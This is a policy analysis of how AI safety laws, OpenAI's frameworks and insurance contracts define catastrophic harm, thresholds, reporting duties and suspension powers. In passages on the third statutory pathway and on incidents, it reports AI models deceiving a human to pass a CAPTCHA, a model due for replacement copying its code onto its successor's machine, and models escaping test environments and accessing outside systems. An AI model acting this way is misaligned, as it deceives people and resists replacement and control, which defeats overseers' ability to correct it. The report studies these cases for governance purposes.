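# How AI laws, insurance contracts and company policies define catastrophic harm

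## What does a definition of catastrophic harm decide?

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence, AI companies' safety policies and many insurance contracts treat very large harm differently from ordinary harm, so each must define it. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois use the term "catastrophic risk", the European Union uses "systemic risk", and OpenAI uses "severe harm". Insurers call an event a catastrophe when it leads to claims from many customers at once.

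Thresholds for catastrophic harm differ widely. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to AGORA's database copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 policy under which the company tracks dangerous abilities in its models, starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If "thousands" means at least two thousand and "hundreds of billions" at least two hundred billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times higher for casualties and 200 times higher for financial losses. The standard generative AI exclusions that US insurers can add to business liability policies don't specify a number of deaths. They remove cover for injury or damage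 arising from generative AI, however many people are hurt.

OpenAI uses both sets of figures. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company complies with Californian and European law, uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident. The document notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The company therefore measures the same models against two thresholds, one to comply with a statute and the other to reflect its own view of which dangers deserve most attention.

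The state laws apply to frontier models, which in practice means the largest general-purpose AI systems. Developers train these models by running calculations over huge amounts of data, and the number of calculations is called training compute. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would take about three years to do that many.

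### What a definition switches on

A definition has no effect until its drafters connect it to a consequence, here called the trigger. The definition then works as a switch.

The mildest duty that a definition triggers is to plan and publish. Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The next mildest is a duty to report. Developers in California must tell the state within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shorten the deadline to 72 hours. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53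 and New York's RAISE Act* points out that California also uses its definition to protect whistleblowers. A developer may not punish safety staff who have reasonable cause to think that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

Other drafters have attached heavier consequences to similar wording. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A second Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit developers' liability. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as that bill is titled, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a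 safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol. Under a company policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further safeguards reduce that risk.

In insurance, the trigger is the size of the loss in money. An insurer takes on other people's possible losses in return for a premium. A reinsurer does the same for insurers, who could not otherwise survive a very bad year. The contract between them usually has an attachment point, the amount of loss above which the reinsurer begins to pay. If the attachment point is $100 million and the reinsurer covers the next $200 million, a $250 million loss costs the insurer $100 million and the reinsurer $150 million. A government backstop, which is a promise to pay for losses above what private insurers can bear, has its own attachment point. Under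 an exclusion, by contrast, the insurer does not pay for a loss that fits the exclusion's wording.

Insurers worry most about accumulation, meaning many losses from one cause, such as a model failing in the same week for thousands of businesses that rely on it. They often call such losses systemic. EU law uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean a large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models.

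Whether a wide definition is strict or lenient depends on what it triggers. If California lowered its threshold from 50 people to 10, developers would have to plan for and report more. If Illinois legislators lowered the threshold in SB 3444, developers would benefit, because the bill's liability shield would cover more accidents. In insurance, a wide exclusion favours the insurer, and a low attachment point favours whoever is collecting from the reinsurer. A lower figure in one document than in another therefore does not always mean more safety.

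Some proposals impose duties that are triggered by a harm they don't define. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) found that the blueprint's rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI never defines. She compares this to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed that law, she writes, there is still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. Without a definition, neither a company nor a regulator can tell whether the company has broken the rule.

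### The seven parts of a definition

Any of these definitions comes apart into seven pieces. SB 53 has an example of each.

1. The measure, or the kinds of loss that count: deaths, serious injuries, and damage to or loss of property.
2. The amount: more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion.
3. The pathway, or the kind of cause: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.
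4. The causal link between the model and the harm: the developer's work on the model, or its use, must "materially contribute".
5. The rule for adding losses together: they must arise from "a single incident".
6. The likelihood: the risk must be "foreseeable and material".
7. The exclusions: among others, information from a model that the public could already find in much the same form elsewhere.

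A risk is catastrophic under SB 53 only if there is a foreseeable and material chance that a single incident, through one of three listed pathways and with the required material contribution, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also not fall under an exclusion. Fifty-one serious injuries with no deaths would meet the harm threshold. Five hundred deaths over a year from a model's bad medical advice would also meet it but fall outside the definition, because bad advice is not a listed pathway and the deaths would not come from a single incident.

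Changes to the less noticeable parts of a definition can matter as much as a change in the number. The three state definitions are nearly identical, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a common template, but New York's legislators first proposed a tighter causal link. According to Gluck, their earlier text required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor" in it. The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the 50 people and the $1 billion but changes the pathway to harm by adding cyber weapons and replacing "expert-level" help with help that is not publicly available. Europe differs most in how it measures harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by a Washington think tank, contrasts the casualty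 and dollar figures in US bills with an EU approach that includes disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

### Risk and harm, harm and capability

The state laws' definitions of "catastrophic risk" apply before any harm has happened, while SB 3444's definition of "critical harm" applies only afterwards. A definition of risk includes a definition of harm and adds a likelihood, which is hard to judge because the state laws give no percentage. A developer and a state official could agree on what a disaster with 51 deaths looks like and still disagree, using tests and forecasts, on whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance of it is "material". Once the harm has happened, its likelihood no longer matters. The dispute is then about how many people died, what the damage cost and whether the model had a real part in it, and the evidence is casualty counts, repair bills and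 computer logs.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and the second is loss of control of the model. Each counts only if it causes at least one death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

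The other distinction is what the threshold measures. A harm threshold measures damage in deaths, injuries or money, while a capability threshold describes what a model can do and treats that ability as a sign that large harm has become possible. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives an example from September 2026. The company concluded that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding required stronger safeguards, and it did not depend on anyone having been harmed.

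Companies use capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities before release but can count casualties only afterward. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The legislature defines the harm, and the company decides which abilities would make it possible and which tests would reveal them. Each step involves judgement. OpenAI describes its evaluations as proxies, and it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it. A model can also cross a threshold without ever hurting anyone, and a much weaker model can do great damage if it is used in the wrong place.

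### The main definitions in December 2026

Of the three state laws, only California's is in force, with a starting date of January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). The Illinois act takes effect the same day, but many of its duties begin only in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was introduced in the House on July 23, 2026 and referred to committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). OpenAI's own threshold may also change, as Constantin reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

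| Definition and source | Status in December 2026 | Deaths or injuries | Dollars | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk, California SB 53 | In force | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage | Safety plan, publication, incident reports |
| Catastrophic risk, New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage | Safety plan, publication, incident reports |
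| Catastrophic risk, Illinois SB 315 | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027, with many duties from 2028 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage | Safety plan, publication, incident reports, yearly outside audit |
| Catastrophic risk, FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, introduced July 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage | Safety plan, audits, reports; suspension of a model if the risk is imminent |
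| Critical harm, Illinois SB 3444 | State bill, introduced February 2026 | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion in property damage | Shield from liability |
| Systemic risk, EU AI Act | In force | No figure | No figure | Duties to assess and reduce risk |
| Severe harm, OpenAI Preparedness Framework | April 2025 version; rewrite reported August 2026 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | Capability thresholds and safeguards |
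| Systemic risk, OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework | Published May 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses | No deployment while remaining risk is too high |
| Standard generative AI exclusions, US business liability insurance | Available to insurers | No figure | No figure | Insurer does not pay |
| Catastrophe reinsurance contracts | In use | Usually no figure | Attachment point, different in each contract | Reinsurer begins to pay |

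## What counts as a catastrophe under the California, New York and Illinois laws?

The three states' nearly identical definitions became law at different times. California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The amendment replaced the original article of the code with one that uses California's definitions, so descriptions written in 2025 may quote wording that no longer exists. The New York State Senate's online copy of the code has the new sections. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *SLED Policy IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary from Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The Illinois duties that start only in 2028 concern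 safety frameworks and audits.

Some summaries misstate or shorten the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the casualty figure as 50 or more people, when the statute requires more than 50. The statute also requires both a listed pathway and harm above the threshold, but the summary lists the three pathways as alternatives to the casualty and dollar figures. On that reading, a model that gave expert advice on weapons would pose a catastrophic risk even if the advice could hurt only one person. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, opens by describing catastrophic risks as those causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and leaves out serious injuries.

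### Likelihood, cause and scale

A catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but neither California's law nor New York's defines those words. In ordinary legal use, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated it, and material if it is big enough to affect a decision.

After vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, Governor Gavin Newsom set up a working group of experts to advise California's legislators. The group wanted the law to follow evidence, and told policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger that AI models add to what people already accept from older tools such as search engines. The committee applied that test in its analysis, and considered whether there is evidence that a large developer's model could cause the harms in question.

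The wording leaves unclear whether the scale of a possible harm is enough to make a risk material. Suppose a developer estimates a one-in-10,000 chance that its model will contribute to 60 deaths, and the same chance that it will contribute to a million. The expected deaths are 0.006 in the first case and 100 in the second. A developer that considers only probability will treat the two risks alike, while one that considers expected deaths may plan for the second and ignore the first. The text seems to allow either approach. It sets a minimum level of harm but no higher tiers, so a bad industrial accident and a worldwide pandemic fall into the same category.

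The developer's activities, which can be developing, storing, using or deploying a model, must also "materially contribute" to the harm. Storing covers the theft of a model from the developer's servers, and using covers a company's own experiments with a model it has never released. The contribution does not have to be the main cause of the harm, but it must be more than trivial. If someone who had planned an attack alone asked a chatbot to translate a train timetable, that would not count. The statutes contain no other test of how large a contribution must be to count as material. Under New York's act, a large developer can still argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

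Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together toward the threshold of 51 people, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet it, but 50 deaths alone would not. "Serious injury" is also undefined, so a court would have to decide whether it includes, for example, lasting psychiatric harm.

The property threshold is harder to apply. California and New York define property as "tangible or intangible", which covers a wrecked power station and, on a natural reading, stolen data or money taken from a bank account. The definition less clearly covers the costs of disruption. A cyberattack that closed shops and payment networks for a week could cost businesses several billion dollars in lost sales while destroying and stealing very little. If lost sales are not "damage to, or loss of, property", the attack might not meet the $1 billion threshold.

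The California and New York laws do exclude a fall in the value of equity, which mainly means company shares. The committee lists this exclusion among the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. It doesn't give the reasoning, but counting such losses would create a practical problem, because a poor product launch can take well over $1 billion off a large company's market value in an afternoon without damaging anything.

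All the harm must arise from "a single incident". This phrase comes right after the property damage in the sentence and could grammatically apply to that alone, but the committee interprets it in its analysis as applying to deaths and injuries too. The requirement excludes harm that builds up through many separate events. The committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a looser draft that covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Under that draft, a model that defrauded 10,000 people of $150,000 each over six months would have passed the $1 billion threshold, because the scheme as a whole caused $1.5 billion in losses. Under the final text, a developer could argue that these were 10,000 incidents, each far too small to count.

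### The three pathways

Harm on this scale counts only if it happens in one of three ways. The committee justifies the list on the grounds of marginal risk, since each one involves an ability that used to require expert knowledge. According to the analysis, a search engine could direct someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model could combine that information and guide the person through making such a pathogen.

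The first pathway is expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It applies whether or not a human is in charge, so it covers a terrorist who uses a model as an adviser. This pathway does not cover help with a conventional bomb. "Expert-level" could mean advice as good as an expert's, or any help that lets a beginner do what only an expert could do before. The second meaning is broader, because mediocre but patient teaching may be enough for a determined beginner.

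The committee cites two pieces of evidence for this pathway. In a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. In a 2022 experiment, researchers changed a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity, and it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours. The drug-discovery example fits the law badly, because SB 53 covers only the largest general-purpose models, not specialised tools. Newsom had cited the danger from small, specialised models as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future, but left them to later legislation.

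The second pathway covers a model that carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. It applies only where there is "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A $2 billion bank theft therefore falls under this pathway if an agent carries it out on its own, but not if a gang directs the model through each step. It is unclear whether the pathway covers a criminal who gives an agent a target and checks the results the next morning, because the statutes don't define how much supervision is meaningful.

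Oddly, this means that helping a human make a nerve agent counts, but helping a human bring down a power grid by hacking it does not. The July draft did not have this gap, because it covered models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The committee justified the final wording by saying that models acting with little or no human prompting can commit crimes in ways that older technology could not. But in the same passage, the committee notes that a large cyberattack once took a skilled computer scientist and that a model can now write the malicious code, which is a better argument for the July draft than for the final wording.

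The short list of crimes omits arson and kidnapping, which the July draft would have covered as serious or violent felonies. Murder is hard to apply to a model because whether a killing is murder depends largely on the killer's state of mind. The statutes give no guidance on how to judge what a model intended, or whether to treat its act as if a human with a guilty mind had committed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the Illinois list includes fraud, which California and New York cover, at least in part, as "theft by false pretense".

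The third pathway, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", is the widest because it requires neither a weapon nor a crime. A model that copied itself to an outside server would clearly qualify. One that continued a task after its user told it to stop might also qualify. In 2025 the committee's evidence came mainly from laboratory tests. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4 told a human worker that it was a person with poor eyesight so that the worker would help it with a puzzle that websites use to block bots. In another, a model due for replacement inserted its code into the computer intended for its successor. The committee acknowledged that experts disagreed considerably about the extent of the risk.

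The evidence has changed since then. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. These incidents fit the third pathway, but they would show a catastrophic risk only if they also made harm above the threshold foreseeable.

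None of the three pathways covers ordinary error, such as the bad medical advice described earlier, or even a sudden chemical leak that kills 200 people because a model misread a gauge. Slower social harms are missing as well. CalMatters (2025) reports critics' complaints that the definition ignores AI's effects on the environment, its power to spread disinformation and its potential to perpetuate sexism and racism. The committee's analysis discusses AI propaganda, biased systems, job losses and the dangers of relying on a few companies' models, but the definition includes none of them. Legislators can deal with such harms in other laws, and a plan for stopping bioweapons would do little about biased hiring. But "catastrophic" in these statutes refers to sudden, violent or criminal events, so the safety plans they require don't cover a harm that arrives gradually, even if it is larger.

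### What the exclusions remove

California and New York exclude the risk from information a model outputs if people can already find it elsewhere in "substantially similar form". A developer therefore doesn't have to count its model's ability to repeat a chemistry textbook as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion follows from the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond existing sources. The committee lists it among the changes legislators made in response to opponents.

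The exclusion's scope depends on the word "form". The facts needed for a dangerous experiment may all be public but scattered over 40 papers, with the mistakes and omissions that make published methods hard to repeat. A model that combined them into one corrected set of instructions would be providing them in a new form, even if the content wasn't new. The committee's comparison with search engines suggests that legislators wanted the law to cover that kind of synthesis. The exclusion also covers only information, so it wouldn't help a developer whose model carried out an attack using well-known methods. The public source must be something other than a foundation model, because otherwise one careless release could exempt every later model that gave the same answers.

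The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a state agency does not have to judge, for example, the risks of a lawful military operation that uses a frontier model. The exclusion does not mention state or foreign governments. The committee again describes it as a response to opponents. Elsewhere, SB 53 goes further and does not apply wherever it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

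The last exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, where the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". It seems redundant, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. It may still reassure developers whose models run inside other companies' products, since it confirms that harm doesn't count merely because the model was part of a system that failed.

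Legislators made several of these narrowing changes late. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. The committee's list of changes is consistent with that report. It shows that legislators added the exclusions, dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Trade groups including the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while Anthropic, a developer that the law would regulate, supported it.

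### Which incidents a developer must report

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, so the states may not hear about serious near misses.

| Category | What must have happened | A near miss outside this category |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them | At least one death or bodily injury | A foreign intelligence service copies the weights, and nobody is hurt |
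| A catastrophic risk that materialises | Harm from that risk, on the natural reading above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold | Police stop a model-assisted chemical attack before anyone is exposed |
| Loss of control of a model | At least one death or bodily injury | A model breaks out of a test and into another company's servers |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls | No injury, but evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk | The model deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke deception |

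The injury requirement was another late change. The July 2025 draft made any theft of a model's weights reportable, along with property damage from a loss of control and any deception outside a test, whether or not the deception showed a higher risk. The committee explains that legislators limited some categories to events that "actually result in harm". This means companies don't have to report every minor security lapse and the state doesn't have to read those reports. But officials may not hear about the theft of a powerful model until someone uses it to hurt people, possibly months later and in another country.

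California's whistleblower chapter defines the first category more broadly. Property damage from stolen weights is enough, and the definition also covers a frontier developer's foundation models below the 10^26 threshold. This broader definition determines which employees are protected (those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents), but it does not widen the duty to report.

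Members of the public can also report incidents in all three states. California and New York review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review one from the public. Reports from either source stay confidential. California exempts them from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, in yearly reports starting on January 1, 2027.

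### Deadlines, penalties and changes to the wording

The states differ more in how they enforce the definition than in the definition itself.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives normal reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
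| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who recommends changes to definitions | Department of Technology, for three terms only | The Financial Services office, for any part of the act | Emergency management agency, for any part of the act |

The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident, while New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. If engineers find strong signs of an incident on Monday and finish their investigation on Friday, New York's deadline will probably be Thursday. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on Friday and that the 15 days start then.

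The 24-hour rule does not cover every imminent risk to life. The risk must come from a critical safety incident, so the event must already belong to one of the four categories. If a model has escaped control without deceiving its developer and is about to disable a hospital's equipment, the 24-hour duty may not begin until the first patient is hurt. Many companies would call the police anyway, and other laws may require them to.

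Penalties in California and New York apply when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Neither state adds a penalty for causing a catastrophe. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue line, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses in both states name only large ones. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties in each of the three states, and New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits under their acts.

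LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, criticises the three laws for requiring developers to report incidents to the state without specifying what investigation follows or what evidence a company must keep. California and New York require developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but that wouldn't preserve the computer logs that investigators need to work out whether a model materially contributed to a death.

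No state agency can change the 50-person or $1 billion figure. Every year from January 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. An earlier version of the California bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power. New York's office can write rules to implement the act and can add reporting requirements, so it could perhaps clarify what a "serious injury" is. From 2028, its yearly reports can recommend changes to any part of the law. The agency in Illinois will also recommend updates, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

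Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects to copying California's arrangement into federal law because updating its definitions requires new legislation. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can revise a definition fairly quickly, while Congress is much slower. On the other hand, fixed figures give companies certainty, and an agency with the power to change the casualty threshold could raise it as well as lower it.

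### How California is putting SB 53 into practice

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then check the companies' claims. The report identifies three early decisions by officials that will shape the law for years: which companies it should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be, and how to pick out the important information about incidents.

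The report also calls on California to strengthen the organisations that test and assess models, and to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It notes that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more serious. Because of the injury requirement, a developer may have no duty to report these incidents if nobody is hurt.

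Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the paper, co-led the working group that first set out the "trust but verify" approach, and has since joined Anthropic. Another co-author, Michael Chen, has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The paper describes SB 53 as a critical first step that California will need to build on. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) is harsher. It finds that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions", when managing catastrophic risk requires proof of what companies can do and verification that they do it. The disagreement is partly about timing. A law that collects evidence can lead to stricter rules later, if the important evidence comes in and legislators act on it.

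On November 18, 2026, eight days after the Carnegie report came out, Newsom's office recommended stricter rules. The state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It would also expand incident reporting and be able to cap the use of AI systems in designing their own successors. Most of these proposals would need new legislation. The main proposals in the announcement would not change the 50-person or $1 billion threshold.

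## What happens when the same numbers decide whether a model can be blocked or a developer sued?

Under California's SB 53, a developer whose model poses a catastrophic risk mostly has to write plans and send reports. During 2026, other drafters used California's figures, or similar ones, and attached far heavier consequences to them. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce switch a model off. A draft bill from Anthropic would let the Commerce Department ask a court to do so. Illinois SB 3444 would determine whether the victims of a disaster could win damages from the developer at all.

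### How the FRONTIER Act rewrites California's definition

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that circulated in June 2026. The draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and would have stopped states from regulating AI development in general. In July the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models separately, as H.R. 9925. The new bill would override state law only on safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It also shortens the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours and drops the draft's protections for whistleblowers.

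The bill's definition of catastrophic risk differs from SB 53's by only a few words and keeps the exclusion for falling share prices.

| Part of the definition | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a weapon | "Expert-level" assistance | Assistance "that is not publicly available" |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same four, plus "cyber weapon" |
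| Model acting alone | No meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | No meaningful human oversight or intervention |
| Theft of model weights as a reportable incident | Only if someone dies or is hurt | Unauthorised access is enough |
| Loss of control as a reportable incident | Only if someone dies or is hurt | Loss of control is enough |

Adding "cyber weapon" closes California's gap for models that help humans carry out cyberattacks, but the bill doesn't define the term. It could cover both a script that steals passwords and a program built to wreck a power station's controls, leaving only the harm threshold to separate them.

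Replacing "expert-level" widens the weapons pathway to include coaching for beginners that falls below expert level, but narrows it by excluding even expert-level help that the public can already get. The bill's separate exclusion for public information doesn't cover information available only from another foundation model, but the weapons pathway has no such proviso. A developer could therefore argue that once a rival has released a model that gives the same help, the help is publicly available and the pathway doesn't apply. A court might well read the two clauses together and reject this argument, but the sponsors could prevent it by adding the same proviso to the weapons pathway.

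The changes to incident reporting probably matter more in practice. Only one of the FRONTIER Act's four kinds of critical safety incident requires harm, compared with three in California. A developer would have to report stolen weights or an escaped model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", and on a literal reading the term covers every escape from a test environment, however brief. That could lead to a great many reports, but officials would also learn about escapes while they are still harmless. A chemical attack that police stop in time could go unreported, because the category for catastrophic risks still requires harm.

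If Congress passed the bill, this definition would displace the state ones for those purposes. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as examples of the statutes the override targets.

### What makes a catastrophic risk "imminent"

The Secretary's power to stop a model depends on an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the U.S. House of Representatives text defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The definition doesn't specify a number of days or a probability.

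Lawyers usually apply "imminent" to harm. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a workplace danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously hurt someone immediately, or before officials could remove it by their ordinary procedures. The FRONTIER Act applies the word to risk instead, and a risk can exist today even if any resulting disaster would be three years away.

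Suppose a company offers a model with weak safeguards that could guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. Nobody is known to be planning an attack, so no harm is about to happen. But a foreseeable and material chance that someone will use the model this way already exists, and is therefore "present". Read literally, the definition would make almost every catastrophic risk from an existing model "imminent", so that word would add very little.

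The developer's lawyers would answer that Congress does not create a second term to mean the same as the first, and that an emergency power can be used only in an emergency. It is unclear which reading a court would prefer. The Secretary could act as soon as worrying test results came in under the literal reading, but would need some sign that an attack or escape was already under way under the narrower one, and by then an order might come too late.

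### Forty-five days, then ninety

The procedure has two stages. In the first, the Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately. The order can stop a model's development, release or internal use, or restrict only some uses. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary decides in writing that there isn't time.

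The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to hold it and rule. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days or seven days after the ruling, whichever comes first. If a company asks for a hearing the day after the order arrives, the order should therefore lapse by day 38, unless the Secretary has moved to the second stage.

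The second stage is a final order, which requires a full written finding and the facts behind it. A final order lasts up to 90 days, so a model could be off for 135 days before any renewal. The Secretary can renew the order for 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. If the risk goes away, the Secretary must lift the order.

Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one is issued, except on constitutional grounds. The federal district court in Washington can then set aside the final order if it is arbitrary, capricious or unlawful. Under that standard, the judge checks whether the official's reasoning is sound instead of making a fresh decision on the evidence, which makes the order easier for the government to defend. A company could have a model blocked for more than six weeks on a preliminary view before any judge had looked at the facts.

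A company would be unlikely to defy an order, because each violation carries a penalty of up to $10 million, every day counts as a separate violation, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order faces up to 10 years in prison. Unless the Secretary says otherwise, an order also applies to fine-tuned copies of the suspended model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer couldn't get around it by training a new model to imitate the old one.

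### Benefits that outweigh a catastrophe

The bill's second test compares a model's catastrophic risk with its benefits. It applies to the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must hire a federally licensed outside evaluator, called an independent verification organisation, to judge whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This means that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

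Unlike SB 53, this test makes clear that a larger possible disaster counts for more than an equally likely smaller one.

Weighing expected harm against expected benefits can let a dangerous model pass if the benefits are large enough. Suppose an evaluator expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits and sees a 10% chance that it will contribute to 50,000 deaths. If the evaluator values each life at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use when they weigh the costs of regulation, the expected loss is 5,000 deaths, or $50 billion. The benefits are twice that, so the model passes, even though few people would call a one-in-ten chance of 50,000 deaths acceptable.

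The wording also leaves out whether the developer could have made the model safer at little cost. In the example, a $1 million safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would save $25 billion in expected losses, but the model passes without it. A court in an ordinary negligence case would give that safeguard considerable weight. The bill also doesn't mention who receives the benefits, although most would go to customers and shareholders, and most of the people killed might be neither. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could fix some of these omissions by regulation, since the bill has that official set minimum requirements for assessments.

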